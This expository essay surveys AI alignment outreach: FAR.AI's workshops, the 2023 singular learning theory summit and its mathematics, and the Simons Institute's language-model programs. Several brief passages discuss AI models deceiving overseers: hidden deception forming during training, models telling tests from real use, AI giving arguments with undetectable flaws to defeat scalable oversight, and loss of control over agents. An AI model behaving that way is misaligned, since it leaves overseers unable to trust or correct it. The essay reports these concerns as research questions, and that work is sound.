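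Five of the eight workshops took place beside NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine learning conferences. This let FAR.AI reach people who didn't attend the workshops. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) mentions an evening social in New Orleans with over 500 guests, and about 250 researchers came to a similar one in Vienna.

The talks are short, so attendees hear about many topics. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 40 presentations in one day, including 20 five-minute talks. Speakers also hold office hours, and attendees can book one-to-one meetings through an app that lists everyone at the event. Researchers have run experiments on arranged meetings at other scientific gatherings, but FAR.AI doesn't seem to have published one of its own.

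Small discussions can bring together people who would otherwise not talk for long. At the Bay Area workshop, Jesse Hoogland, who runs the alignment research group Timaeus, told Filan in *38.2 - Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* that his highlight of the first day was Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind explaining a popular meme about language models "in extreme detail" to Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Hoogland also said he thought about which questions in other people's research his group's methods might help answer, then approached those people to talk. Events like this make that easy for him, but he was already an alignment researcher.

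The event page *London Alignment Workshop* says that everything people say at the venue or on the app is off the record by default, though speakers in the main room can choose to go on the record. A senior professor can therefore ask a basic question without having it reported later. The rule also makes it harder for outsiders to trace a collaboration to a conversation at the workshop, unless the people involved mention it.

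### From newcomers to insiders?

Sutskever's stated aim was to introduce outsiders to alignment. The New Orleans workshop still opened with an introduction for them, *AGI Safety*, in which Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, covered the history of the subject and then four areas of research. But FAR.AI's report already described the workshop's central focus as uniting the alignment community. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes safety practitioners trying to make their field more like engineering. FAR.AI now says, in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, that its events and grants build a wider field around its own initial ideas.

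The share of academics among the speakers has also fallen. By a rough count, 14 of the 25 people on Ngo's list for San Francisco held university posts, although some of them also worked for AI companies. In London, only 12 of 34 speakers came from universities or academic institutes, while 8 came from Google DeepMind. The lack of a nearby machine learning conference to supply professors probably doesn't explain London's lower share, because the share was about as low in Seoul.

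The subjects of the talks suggest a similar shift. In San Francisco, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gave a short talk titled "More intelligent agents behave less coherently". If that is true, it undermines the idea of a superintelligence that pursues a single goal with perfect consistency. In London, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind criticized much theoretical alignment work for ignoring how developers train and deploy models. His criticism is useful, but it is aimed mainly at people who already work on alignment.

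The series still brings in new speakers, however. At least 10 of the 34 London speakers had spoken at an earlier workshop, a similar proportion to the New Orleans Alignment Workshop, where at least 8 of the 35 people on the session list had done so, even though London had six earlier workshops to draw speakers from. Stephen Casper of MIT is an exception, having spoken at every workshop since the second. But most of the new speakers in London already worked on AI safety or policy. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, who presented a new measure of how much structure data contains, was one of the few who seem to have come from elsewhere in machine learning.

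Speaker lists are an imperfect guide to the audience, since organisers choose experts to speak but may still invite novices to listen. FAR.AI has not published the share of newcomers at any workshop. The workshops in Asia may also have reached researchers who had little contact with alignment groups in California and London. In Seoul, speakers from Tsinghua, Fudan and Alibaba presented their own work on safety. Earlier workshops may also have won over some of the professors who now count as insiders. There is fairly good evidence that the workshops' content has moved towards specialists, but much weaker evidence that the workshops have stopped attracting outsiders.

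### One newcomer's two days in London

Kyung Eun Lim moved from physics and industrial machine learning into an AI safety fellowship before attending her first workshop. She was new to the field but had already decided to enter it. The form she filled in asked about her experience, what she wanted from the event and whom she hoped to meet. Lim estimates that FAR.AI invited about 15% of the fellows who applied, and the fellowship had accepted fewer than 1% of its applicants.

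Lim's project was about unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Testing a model's answers can't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped revealing it, so she wanted to look inside the model. Researchers can do this by studying activations, the signals that pass through the network as it processes an input, or weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training. Lim asked many attendees why most researchers prefer activations, given that these change with every input. Some defended the preference. Others asked her what exactly she was trying to find out, which she found more useful than any direct answer.

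She had three or four scheduled meetings a day, plus many conversations over meals. In two of the meetings, different people recommended that she talk to the same researcher, who then criticised her project as if he were reviewing a paper. Over coffee, another researcher showed her a paper in progress and suggested they might collaborate after the fellowship.

Lim's account of how a short workshop can help is believable, and the specific advice she got would have been hard to get by email. But she wrote it the same month, when the collaboration was only a possibility. Her experience is also weak evidence of how a workshop would help a professor with an established research agenda, the kind of guest the series began with. The workshop improved a project Lim was already doing, while the professor would have to take time from other work.

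### What FAR.AI has reported about results

FAR.AI seems never to have published a follow-up survey of attendees, a count of the collaborations they began, or a figure for grants they later received. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) says the workshops should help people find collaborators and stay engaged in the field, but it gives only attendance figures for them. The current *Events* page promises "lasting connections" but gives no numbers.

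That page does include three testimonials. Besides Dragan's praise, it quotes Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin, who calls the workshop the most productive academic event per unit of time he has attended, and Bengio, who praises FAR.AI's conferences in general. FAR.AI chose whom to quote, and all three were already deeply involved in the series. Dragan and Knox have each served on a program committee, and Bengio has given three keynotes.

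Of the 18 people who gave only short talks in San Francisco, 8 spoke again in New Orleans ten months later. One was Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor whose first talk was about tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. His second, that December, was about OpenAI's work on preparing for dangerous AI capabilities. The timing is consistent with the workshop having changed his career, but OpenAI was recruiting widely that year and may have approached him anyway.

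In London, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon proposed using game theory to design safety tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. A listener had suggested something close to this to Cotra at the 2023 workshop where Conitzer first spoke, but there is no public evidence that Cotra's talk gave him the idea. Conitzer's own talk that year was about a lab he already had for research on cooperative AI.

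The clearest joint product of a FAR.AI event is a position paper from outside the alignment workshop series. According to *Past Events*, it came out of a specialised workshop in April 2024 that brought together scientists who had independently arrived at similar ideas about quantitative safety guarantees. As with MIRI's paper on FairBot, the meeting helped people who were already interested finish something together.

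The workshops may be worth holding even if they rarely change anyone's research. Open Philanthropy recommended a $166,500 grant for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,100 per participant. The grant would not have paid for three years of a graduate student's work, so it would look cheap if the workshop led even two or three professors to take up alignment. This calculation leaves out the guests' time and any other funding, and nobody has established that the workshop had that effect.

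A survey would at least have given some indication. Magdalena Wache published one that asked participants in a different AI safety retreat, four months later, what had changed. The 36 people who replied were about 54% of those who attended, and 7 of them had started research collaborations with people from the retreat. If none of the people who didn't reply had done so, the rate for the whole group was about one in ten. People with good news may have been more likely to reply. Some of the collaborations may also have ended soon afterwards, so a second survey a year later would have been more informative.

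## The 2023 summit on singular learning theory and the mathematics it taught

In June 2023, four months after the San Francisco workshop, a small group of mathematicians and alignment researchers held a two-week summit in Berkeley on singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Neural networks are models of this kind, and the organisers hoped SLT would help them tell when a network is learning something new.

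### Watanabe's theory and the 2011 workshop

Much of classical statistics assumes that models are regular, meaning that any change to a model's parameters changes its predictions. As data accumulate, the plausible settings then close in on a single best one, and their distribution approaches a bell curve. This assumption fails for neural networks. In a common design, doubling the weights that feed into a neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the output exactly the same. The best settings therefore form lines and surfaces instead of a single point, and these may cross one another or come to a sharp edge at places geometers call singularities.

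Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, studied these models using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. He presented the approach to algebraic statisticians in Berkeley (Watanabe, 2008, *Algebraic Geometrical Method in Singular Statistical Estimation*) and published the main results in a book the next year. Few other statisticians took notice. To change this, Watanabe, Bernd Sturmfels and Russell Steele organised a workshop in Palo Alto, held from 12 to 16 December 2011 (American Institute of Mathematics, *Singular learning theory*). They wanted to introduce statisticians to the theory, list open problems for geometers, and write core materials that both groups could read.

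The institute credits the workshop with two papers, one by Sturmfels on the geometry of Markov chains and a 2013 paper in which Watanabe introduced a criterion for comparing singular models that statisticians now use in practice. But each paper's sole author was also an organiser of the workshop and might well have written it anyway. A joint project between Steele and Shaowei Lin, a young Berkeley mathematician who spoke at the workshop, looks more like a new collaboration. Lin (2012) presented it seven months later in *Studying Model Asymptotics with Singular Learning Theory*. However, Lin (2011) had already lectured on SLT at McGill, Steele's university, in September 2011, so the project may have started before the Palo Alto workshop.

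The *AIM 2011 Singular Learning Theory slides* are on the website of Andrew Critch, who attended MIRI's workshop in April 2013. He seems to have known about both singular learning theory and alignment research ten years before the summit, but there is no sign that he or anyone else tried to combine them then.

### How the theory reached alignment researchers

Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, eventually connected them. Murfet told Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that progress in AI had made him look for a way to study deep learning with the mathematics he knew. When he first opened Watanabe's book, he thought geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics. He put the book away and came back to it later.

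Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, then emailed to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email, and when he did reply, he said he didn't think the theory was useful for that. The alignment papers he found easiest to follow, by theorists such as Vanessa Kosoy and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, seemed to have little to do with statistical learning. He changed his mind after more reading and many conversations, especially with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared about alignment. He also had a personal reason. He had always thought of mathematics as a slow collective effort to understand the world, and he found it harder to stay motivated if machines would soon do the same work for five cents' worth of electricity.

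Jesse Hoogland also brought the theory to alignment researchers. He wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* in the winter of 2022–23, while he was a scholar in the MATS mentoring program. Filan remembers that Hoogland told him about a strange mathematical theory around that time, and that he politely told Hoogland to follow his dreams.

Murfet took up alignment because one correspondent persisted after Murfet had said no, and because a student he respected was already worried about the problem. He did not come to the field through a meeting, though he was later one of the summit's main teachers.

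### Free energy and the learning coefficient

The main result of SLT concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which gives every parameter setting a probability and revises these probabilities as data arrive. Suppose we group settings that handle the task in a similar way into regions. A region's free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability it receives, up to a constant shared by all regions. Regions with lower free energy therefore receive more probability, and a difference of 1 between two regions changes their odds by a factor of about 2.7.

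For large amounts of data, Watanabe's formula gives the free energy F of a region as

> F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

where the logarithms are natural and

- n is the number of data points;
- L is the average loss per data point at the best setting in the region, which measures how badly that setting predicts;
- λ (lambda) is the learning coefficient, which measures the region's effective complexity;
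- m is the multiplicity, a whole number of at least 1 that makes a smaller correction.

The formula leaves out terms that stay roughly constant as n grows, including the effect of the learner's initial beliefs. Murfet warns that these terms can still matter at the values of n researchers use in small experiments.

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1. Lin (2011) explains in *What is Singular Learning Theory?* that the formula then becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for penalising models with many parameters. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than d/2, so counting parameters can overstate the model's complexity.

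Two examples, each with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, show how large the difference can be. The excess loss is the amount by which a parameter setting's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss.

If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², its graph is a round bowl with a single lowest point. This is the regular case, so λ = 1 and m = 1. With 10,000 data points, the complexity terms come to log 10,000, or about 9.2.

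If the excess loss is w₁²w₂², it is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form two flat valleys that cross at the origin. Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so the complexity terms come to 9.2/2 − log 9.2, or about 2.4.

The cross has a lower penalty because it contains far more good settings. With 10,000 data points, a learner can barely distinguish settings whose excess loss is below about 1/10,000. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, about 5.6% of all settings in the cross are that good, compared with about 0.008% in the bowl, a ratio of about 700. The formula's gap of 6.8 corresponds to a factor of about 900, which is close, given the constant terms it omits.

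### Where the geometry comes in

For the bowl, statisticians can approximate the free energy with Laplace's method, which divides by a measure of the curvature at the best point. The method fails at the centre of the cross because the curvature there is zero. *Singular Learning Theory* (Lin 2011), a talk given on the first day of the Palo Alto workshop, opens with an integral of this shape.

Watanabe solved this by changing coordinates. A theorem by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a suitable change turns even a complicated excess loss into a product of powers, at least locally. We can then find λ one coordinate at a time. If the excess loss contains a coordinate u raised to the power 2k, and the change of coordinates multiplies small areas by u to the power h, that coordinate contributes (h + 1)/(2k). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest contribution, and the multiplicity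 is the number of coordinates that have that smallest value.

The cross is already a product, so no change of coordinates is needed. Each parameter appears squared and contributes 1/2. Because the two values are equal, λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The bowl's excess loss, w₁² + w₂², is a sum, so it needs a change of variables. Setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies small areas by |u|. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so v doesn't affect λ or m. The coordinate u contributes (1 + 1)/2, so λ = 1 and m = 1, as before.

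Murfet told Filan that when the excess loss near a setting is just a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. If a model has ten parameters and its loss depends on only eight of them in this way, then λ = 4 and the other two can vary freely. Real networks are rarely this simple, and Murfet recalls that working out λ for one model used to take a doctoral student and some very difficult algebraic geometry.

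### How a learner can change its mind suddenly

The formula describes a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity that changes as data accumulate. The benefit of a lower loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. Learning may therefore favor a simple, less accurate region at first and a complex, more accurate one later.

Suppose region A contains language models that predict the next word from the previous word alone, and region B contains models that also use earlier occurrences of the same phrase. If B's loss is 0.01 lower and its learning coefficient is 5 higher, then, ignoring other differences, B becomes more probable than A when 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, at about n = 4,170.

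| Data points | B's advantage from lower loss | B's cost from complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for A |
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | 330 to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Even |
| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 19 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for B |

The learner gives almost no weight to B for the first 3,500 data points, although B is the better region in the long run. By 5,000, it gives almost none to A. This shift is called a phase transition, by analogy with water that cools steadily and then freezes.

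If similar transitions happen when engineers train a network, they matter a great deal for safety. A network's behaviour is roughly predictable between transitions, but as the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out in July 2023, extrapolation fails at a transition because the change is sudden. Developers who tested a model just before it acquired a dangerous ability might see no warning in the results.

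The learning coefficient might also detect changes that barely show in the loss. In the example, the loss falls by only 0.01 while λ jumps by 5. A large network learns many things at once, and Murfet points out that its overall loss can keep falling smoothly because it is memorising the names of US presidents while something different develops elsewhere in the network.

To use the coefficient this way, researchers have to estimate it at one trained network, where they call it the local learning coefficient. Murfet's colleague Susan Wei and his doctoral student Edmund Lau tried a method that takes little compute. It samples parameter settings near the trained one and measures how much the loss rises. Murfet was very pessimistic about whether the method would work in large networks, but it later gave fairly accurate estimates for simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters. Researchers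 could check these estimates because Miki Aoyagi, who had also spoken at the 2011 workshop, had worked out the true values. Nobody knows the true values for language models, so Murfet trusts changes in the estimates more than their absolute size.

The argument has a serious gap, however. The formula describes how an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to all settings at once, behaves as the amount of data grows. Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which keeps a single setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss. Both processes depend on the shape of the loss, but no theorem shows that their transitions match.

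### Two weeks in Berkeley

In their call for participants, *Singularities against the singularity*, the organisers said they aimed to familiarise alignment researchers with SLT, start collaborations, and develop tools based on the theory. Registration was free, and Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, invited anyone to join.

The summit opened on 19 June with a week of tutorials, which the organisers streamed from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research centre in Berkeley. The lectures covered thermodynamics, catastrophe theory (the study of how gradual changes produce sudden jumps), algebraic geometry and then SLT. The week also included introductions to alignment and interpretability. The organisers designed it for people with a technical undergraduate degree. Liam Carroll, whose master's thesis Murfet had supervised, wrote *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular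 Learning Theory* and its sequels partly as a companion to the lectures.

The second week took place in person, with research talks and open discussion. Participants applied the first week's mathematics to a "toy model of superposition", a tiny network that has to represent more features than it has room for. The organisers also planned a weekend hackathon for building tools. The program was more demanding than FAR.AI's workshops, because visitors had to follow a week of mathematics before the research talks made much sense. They could then start using what they had learned while the teachers were still present.

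About 140 people took part online and 40 in person, according to the organisers' later funding application on Manifund, a website where research projects seek donations. The organisers don't seem to have published a list of participants or their fields, so we can't tell how many academics were new to alignment. The known speakers included Murfet, Wei and Lin, who knew the mathematics, Watanabe, who gave a keynote address, and Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, who came from alignment. Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, took a week off to hear the tutorials, and the recordings include him asking what he calls basic questions. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), he recalls enjoying the tutorials even though he skipped "the fun bit".

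Mathematicians spent most of the summit's first week teaching their own subject to alignment researchers, who usually do the teaching at these meetings. Academics may find this kind of invitation easier to accept because they already have the expertise it requires.

### The agenda written at its close

On 12 July, soon after the summit ended, four of the people behind it published a research agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023). They proposed studying how structure forms inside a network during training, one phase transition at a time. Most interpretability research at the time examined networks after training. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an animal's body by following its growth from an embryo.

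They gave three reasons to focus on phase transitions. Researchers had already found several abrupt changes in training. In physics, measurable quantities change sharply at a phase transition, which suggests that transitions in training should be easy to detect. And different networks might go through similar transitions, just as every mouse has the same organs in the same places. If so, researchers could apply what they learned from one network to others.

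The agenda rests on the conjecture that most of the abrupt changes observed in training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT. If that is right, other researchers could use measurements such as the learning coefficient to tell when to examine a network and which of its parts had changed. Ideally, developers could stop training when they saw a dangerous ability such as deception begin to form.

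Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the agenda could fail. Transitions might be so rare that most structure forms gradually, or so common that researchers can't pick out the important ones. Each transition might involve most of the network, so researchers would have to interpret the whole network again every time. Or the structures might be so isolated that understanding each one doesn't explain the network as a whole. They planned six months of tests, beginning with the toy model and a known change in how language models learn to continue repeated patterns. Readers could tell fairly soon whether the agenda was going badly, which is unusual for an agenda of this kind.

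The Manifund application describes the agenda as the summit's culmination, but it credits Murfet with first proposing developmental interpretability in an earlier plan, which grew out of seminars at metauni, an online learning community he had founded. The four authors, who also included Stan van Wingerden, were organisers or speakers, and none was a newcomer drawn in by the summit. The summit probably gave them a deadline, an audience and the chance to work out their ideas in detail.

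### The follow-on conference at Wytham Abbey

The organisers provided recordings of the June summit and held three more events within five months, which gave people who had become interested several chances to come back. These were a four-day workshop in Amsterdam in September with collaborators at the university there, a hackathon in Melbourne in October, and a week-long conference at Wytham Abbey, near Oxford, from 5 to 12 November.

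van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, offered free admission, meals and lodging, though not travel to Oxford. Applicants didn't need to have attended the summit. They didn't need to believe that AI was dangerous, either. The organisers said that they did believe it, but that sceptics were welcome to learn about the theory or contribute to it on their own terms.

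That policy risked the same drift away from alignment that MIRI had noticed, but the organisers at Wytham had less reason to worry about it, because a better estimate of the learning coefficient would help their agenda regardless of why a mathematician produced it.

The conference reached academics outside the usual circles. Timaeus, the research organisation that Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and van Wingerden had announced in October, reported guests from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. A two-day program for senior researchers followed, covering long-term open problems.

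One idea can be traced to Wytham with some confidence. Murfet told Filan that he and his student Will Troiani thought of it at a meeting there, while Murfet was discussing related questions with specialists in linear logic, a branch of mathematical logic. Some alignment researchers had argued that training tends to favour whatever has the shortest description. Murfet and Troiani's idea was that a Bayesian learner may also favour robustness. Short instructions are of little use if a small mistake in carrying them out ruins the result, so a longer set that tolerates errors can have a lower learning coefficient. Murfet later wrote up the idea, including a precise version for a theoretical computer. The meeting seems to have helped, but it didn't start the partnership, since he and Troiani already worked together.

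### Objections and replies

Some readers doubted that the agenda was new. In the comments on it, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea quoted an earlier proposal by Naomi Saphra of Harvard that anyone who studies a trained model should repeat the analysis on copies saved during training. Hoogland agreed that the first phase of the work would do much the same, but said the main difference was its emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. The agenda had already credited Saphra in a footnote.

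Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could see a transition coming, or only recognise it once the new structure was in place. Murfet replied that a network's performance is a late sign of a transition, and that in the toy model the learning coefficient had begun to change earlier. He didn't know whether that change would come early enough to catch a structure as it started to form. Samin had also asked whether such knowledge would help people build more powerful AI. Murfet's reply didn't address that, but the Manifund application described the risk as quite low for the next year, with less confidence about the longer term, and included a request for money to have someone assess the question.

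Others thought there was too much mathematics for the result. One commenter on Carroll's introduction argued that simple counting leads to the same conclusions without algebraic geometry. If far more parameter settings produce one behaviour than another, a learner will tend to find the first. The comparison of the bowl and the cross partly supports this, because its percentages come from measuring areas. But researchers cannot count the settings of a real network, though they can at least estimate its learning coefficient.

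Kosoy raised her reservations in a review written about a year and a half after the agenda. She considered developmental interpretability one of the most interesting approaches to alignment, because it is a direct attempt to understand deep learning and combines theory with experiments. But she wasn't convinced that phase transitions should be its central subject. She would have given more attention to generalisation, or how a network behaves on inputs that weren't in its training data. Alignment training is worth little if its effects disappear in unfamiliar situations, and a general theory might also help machines infer human values from human behaviour.

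Kosoy also thought SLT lacked two essential pieces. The first is a link between ideal Bayesian learning, which no computer can carry out at scale, and the methods engineers use. She suggested extending the theory to some practical algorithm that approaches the Bayesian ideal if it runs long enough. The second is an explanation of what makes neural networks special, since the theory applies to a huge range of singular models and most of them are useless. If researchers found both, she wrote, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

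Nobody seems to have answered her review directly, but Murfet had already discussed both problems. He told Filan that he didn't expect anyone to prove the link to gradient descent soon. He argued that researchers can use the learning coefficient without that proof, because it measures how the loss responds when they disturb the weights, and that people will trust it if it keeps changing at the same moments as independently observed structure. This is a reasonable defence of the measurements, but it gives up some of what made the theory attractive, since researchers already had plenty of useful measurements without theorems behind them. By February 2024, Timaeus had also begun to speak of "developmental stages", because the transitions it was finding in small language models were not necessarily fast.

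The sharpest criticism came a week after the Wytham conference, when Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise. His example was a learning machine with 15 parameters that fits polynomials, built so that an implausible curve can have a lower learning coefficient than a simple one. A machine with one parameter, w, whose only output is the number 5 + w², illustrates the same point. The output 5 has a learning coefficient of 1/4, and every larger output has 1/2. A Bayesian learner will therefore favour 5 when the data fit several answers about equally well, but only because someone built the machine that way.

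In the discussion that followed, Murfet separated two questions. The first was how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all. He thought SLT came close to answering this, since an ideal Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the lowest possible by about λ/n, however many parameters the model has. The second was why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. He agreed with Skalse that the theory had no answer to this yet. It only turns the question into one of why networks trained on such data have low learning coefficients.

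Two weeks of teaching had made people enthusiastic about SLT, but Murfet also conceded that some people "at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere" mistakenly believed it had already solved the harder problem. He accepted that introductory posts with confident titles had helped to mislead them. Carroll defended the titles in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, arguing that almost nobody had heard of the theory when he wrote his, and that a cautious introduction might have lost readers before they knew what it was about.

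## The Simons Institute's programs on large language models, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023, two months after the two-week summit on singular learning theory, the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing held a five-day workshop on large language models in Berkeley. It then ran a special program on them throughout the 2024–25 academic year. Theoretical computer scientists could spend months there and hear from people who worried about alignment, though alignment was only one of the program's subjects.

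### How a program works and who pays

The institute opened in 2012 on the Berkeley campus with a $60 million grant from the Simons Foundation. It usually runs two semester-long programs at a time. A small committee of researchers organises each one and typically brings 60 to 70 people to Berkeley for long stays. Some are senior professors, and others are young researchers on the institute's fellowships. More people visit only for the workshops.

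A program opens with a "boot camp", a week of tutorials that gives visitors from different fields a common background. One lecture, by Surya Ganguli of Stanford, lasts 93 minutes and is listed on Class Central as *Large Language Models and Transformers*. Several workshops follow, each about a week long, and the institute posts recordings online about two weeks after each one. Between workshops, visitors can work on whatever they like with whoever is around.

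Even the workshops leave people a lot of time to talk. The first day of the April 2025 workshop on safety had four one-hour talks and a two-hour lunch, a much looser schedule than that of FAR.AI's event in Singapore that month. *AI Meets Neuroscience* (Bzdok, 2025) describes long breaks and open discussion among neuroscientists, linguists and AI researchers at an earlier workshop. Bzdok was not a neutral observer, since he helped direct IVADO, the Montreal research consortium that paid part of the cost.

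IVADO, whose founding scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, funded and organised the spring 2025 semester jointly with the institute. IVADO (2024) planned to send 8 to 10 people from Canadian universities for long stays. It also offered travel grants of 3,000 Canadian dollars per workshop, with priority for doctoral students and other early-career researchers. According to IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers*, applicants had to work on language models or a related subject but didn't need a background in alignment. The Simons Foundation and Google paid for computing, as two visitors acknowledge in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025).

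### How much of the program was about alignment

The 2023 workshop was mainly about explaining language models. Its speakers asked why performance improves so predictably as models grow, how a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and what this means for linguistics. In San Francisco that February, Ilya Sutskever had urged machine learning researchers to take alignment seriously, but at this workshop he spoke about generalisation. Judging by the titles, only three of the 24 full-length talks came close to alignment. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind asked whether alignment training survives deliberate attacks, Paul Christiano discussed how to make explanations of a network's behaviour mathematically precise, and Scott Aaronson spoke about watermarking the text a model produces, which he was working on at OpenAI.

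The special year gave alignment a larger place from the start. Class Central's *LLM Safety, Alignment, and Generalization* describes a boot camp lecture by Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, who argued that developers of very capable models will need to make a positive case that their models are safe. That would require understanding how training data shape a model's beliefs and motives. But the first semester also included a workshop on transformers, the network design behind most language models, as a model of computation, so a theorist could spend the autumn on what transformers can and can't compute rather than on alignment.

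In the spring, the organisers put nearly all the safety talks into one week.

| Workshop | Talks | Talks on alignment or safety, by title |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models and transformers, August 2023 | 24 | 3 |
| Cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience, February 2025 | 21 | 1 |
| The future of language models, March–April 2025 | 21 | 0 |
| Safety-Guaranteed LLMs, April 2025 | 23 | The whole workshop |

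Boaz Barak of Harvard gave the only safety talk at IVADO's *LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience*, and he gave another talk with the same title as that one in April. Speakers at IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers* concentrated on better reasoning, training and network designs. The agendas for these two workshops omit the titles of nine talks, so the counts of safety talks could be slightly low. The safety workshop accounted for only about a third of the spring's talks.

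### Watermarks and copyright in autumn 2024

The special year's first workshop with "alignment" in its name also covered trust, watermarking and copyright. In Class Central's 24-minute *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, Dawn Song of Berkeley discusses all four topics. Other speakers addressed narrower technical questions, and at least four discussed how to identify a model's output or its origin.

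Aaronson's *Watermarking LLM Outputs* was about the technical and political obstacles that had kept companies from widely adopting watermarks. Rohith Kuditipudi of Stanford, in *Distortion-Free Mechanisms for Language Model Provenance*, presented a watermark that survives edits to a fixed fraction of the text, and a way to test from two models' weights whether the models were trained independently. A talk on *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks* extended earlier cryptographic work to adversaries who insert and delete words as well as replace them.

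The copyright talks were further from alignment. *Open Technical Questions in Generative AI Copyright and Risk Mitigation*, by Yangsibo Huang of Google, covered how to measure the risk of infringement and how to pay copyright owners fairly. *Differential Privacy in the Clean Room*, by Aloni Cohen of the University of Chicago, considered a mathematical guarantee that a trained model would be almost the same if any one item were missing from its training data. Cohen compared this to clean-room design, in which engineers build a product without seeing the one they might otherwise copy. If a model would have produced much the same output without a particular book, it is harder to argue that it copied the book.

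Preventing a model from copying a novel has little to do with whether a very capable AI does what people intend. Watermarking is harder to classify. Aaronson reports that colleagues in alignment sometimes tell him they want to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, not catch students who cheat. He answers that watermarking raises the more general question of whether people can make an AI's output always recognisable as coming from it. That is a fair defence, but the workshop's broad title still let theorists come to an alignment meeting and talk about problems for which they already had good definitions, which most alignment problems lack.

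### The safety workshop of April 2025

"Safety-Guaranteed LLMs" ran from 14 to 18 April 2025. Bengio organised it with Siva Reddy of McGill, Sasha Rush of Cornell and Umesh Vazirani of Berkeley, and they described its flavour as "futuristic". They wanted speakers to concentrate on theory and discuss how a superintelligent model could remain safe. The agenda in IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists 23 speakers, who fall roughly into three groups.

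| Group | Number | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists | 3 | Barak, Goldwasser, Piliouras |
| Machine learning academics | 13 | Bengio, Cohen, Courville, Gidel, Grosse, Kolter, Malkin, Pal, Raghunathan, Reddy, Song, Sridhar, Steinhardt |
| Staff of alignment and safety organisations or company safety teams | 7 | Dalrymple, Hendrycks, Hilton, Irving, Lowe, Murfet, Perez |

Some speakers fit more than one category. Barak also worked at OpenAI, Daniel Murfet is a mathematician who had by then joined Timaeus, and Michael Cohen of Berkeley spoke about the risk that advanced AI agents could cause human extinction, an unusual subject for a machine learning academic. Six of the 13 academics in the second row belonged to IVADO. However they are classified, few of the speakers at this theory institute were theorists new to alignment. The organisers mostly brought in people who already worked on safety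 or machine learning, and theorists could listen to them.

Companies are developing AI agents, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals, and Bengio fears that people could lose control of them. He asked the audience to consider building a different kind of AI. IVADO's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes his proposal, "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Bengio hoped that such a system could speed up research, including safety research, and check the actions of less trustworthy agents.

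Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether scalable oversight, in which people supervise AI with help from other AI, could provide an asymptotic guarantee. Such a guarantee holds in the limit as some quantity, such as training, grows. According to a podcast summary, Metacast's *Asymptotic Safety Guarantees Based On Scalable Oversight* (2025), he expected existing methods to fail, partly because an AI can give arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. Theorists would then need to find a method without this weakness.

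Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, presented "Probabilistic Safety Guarantees Using Model Internals". Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding such an input. ARC hopes to estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing its internal workings, rather than relying only on samples of its output. A mathematician could work on this without first settling what human values are.

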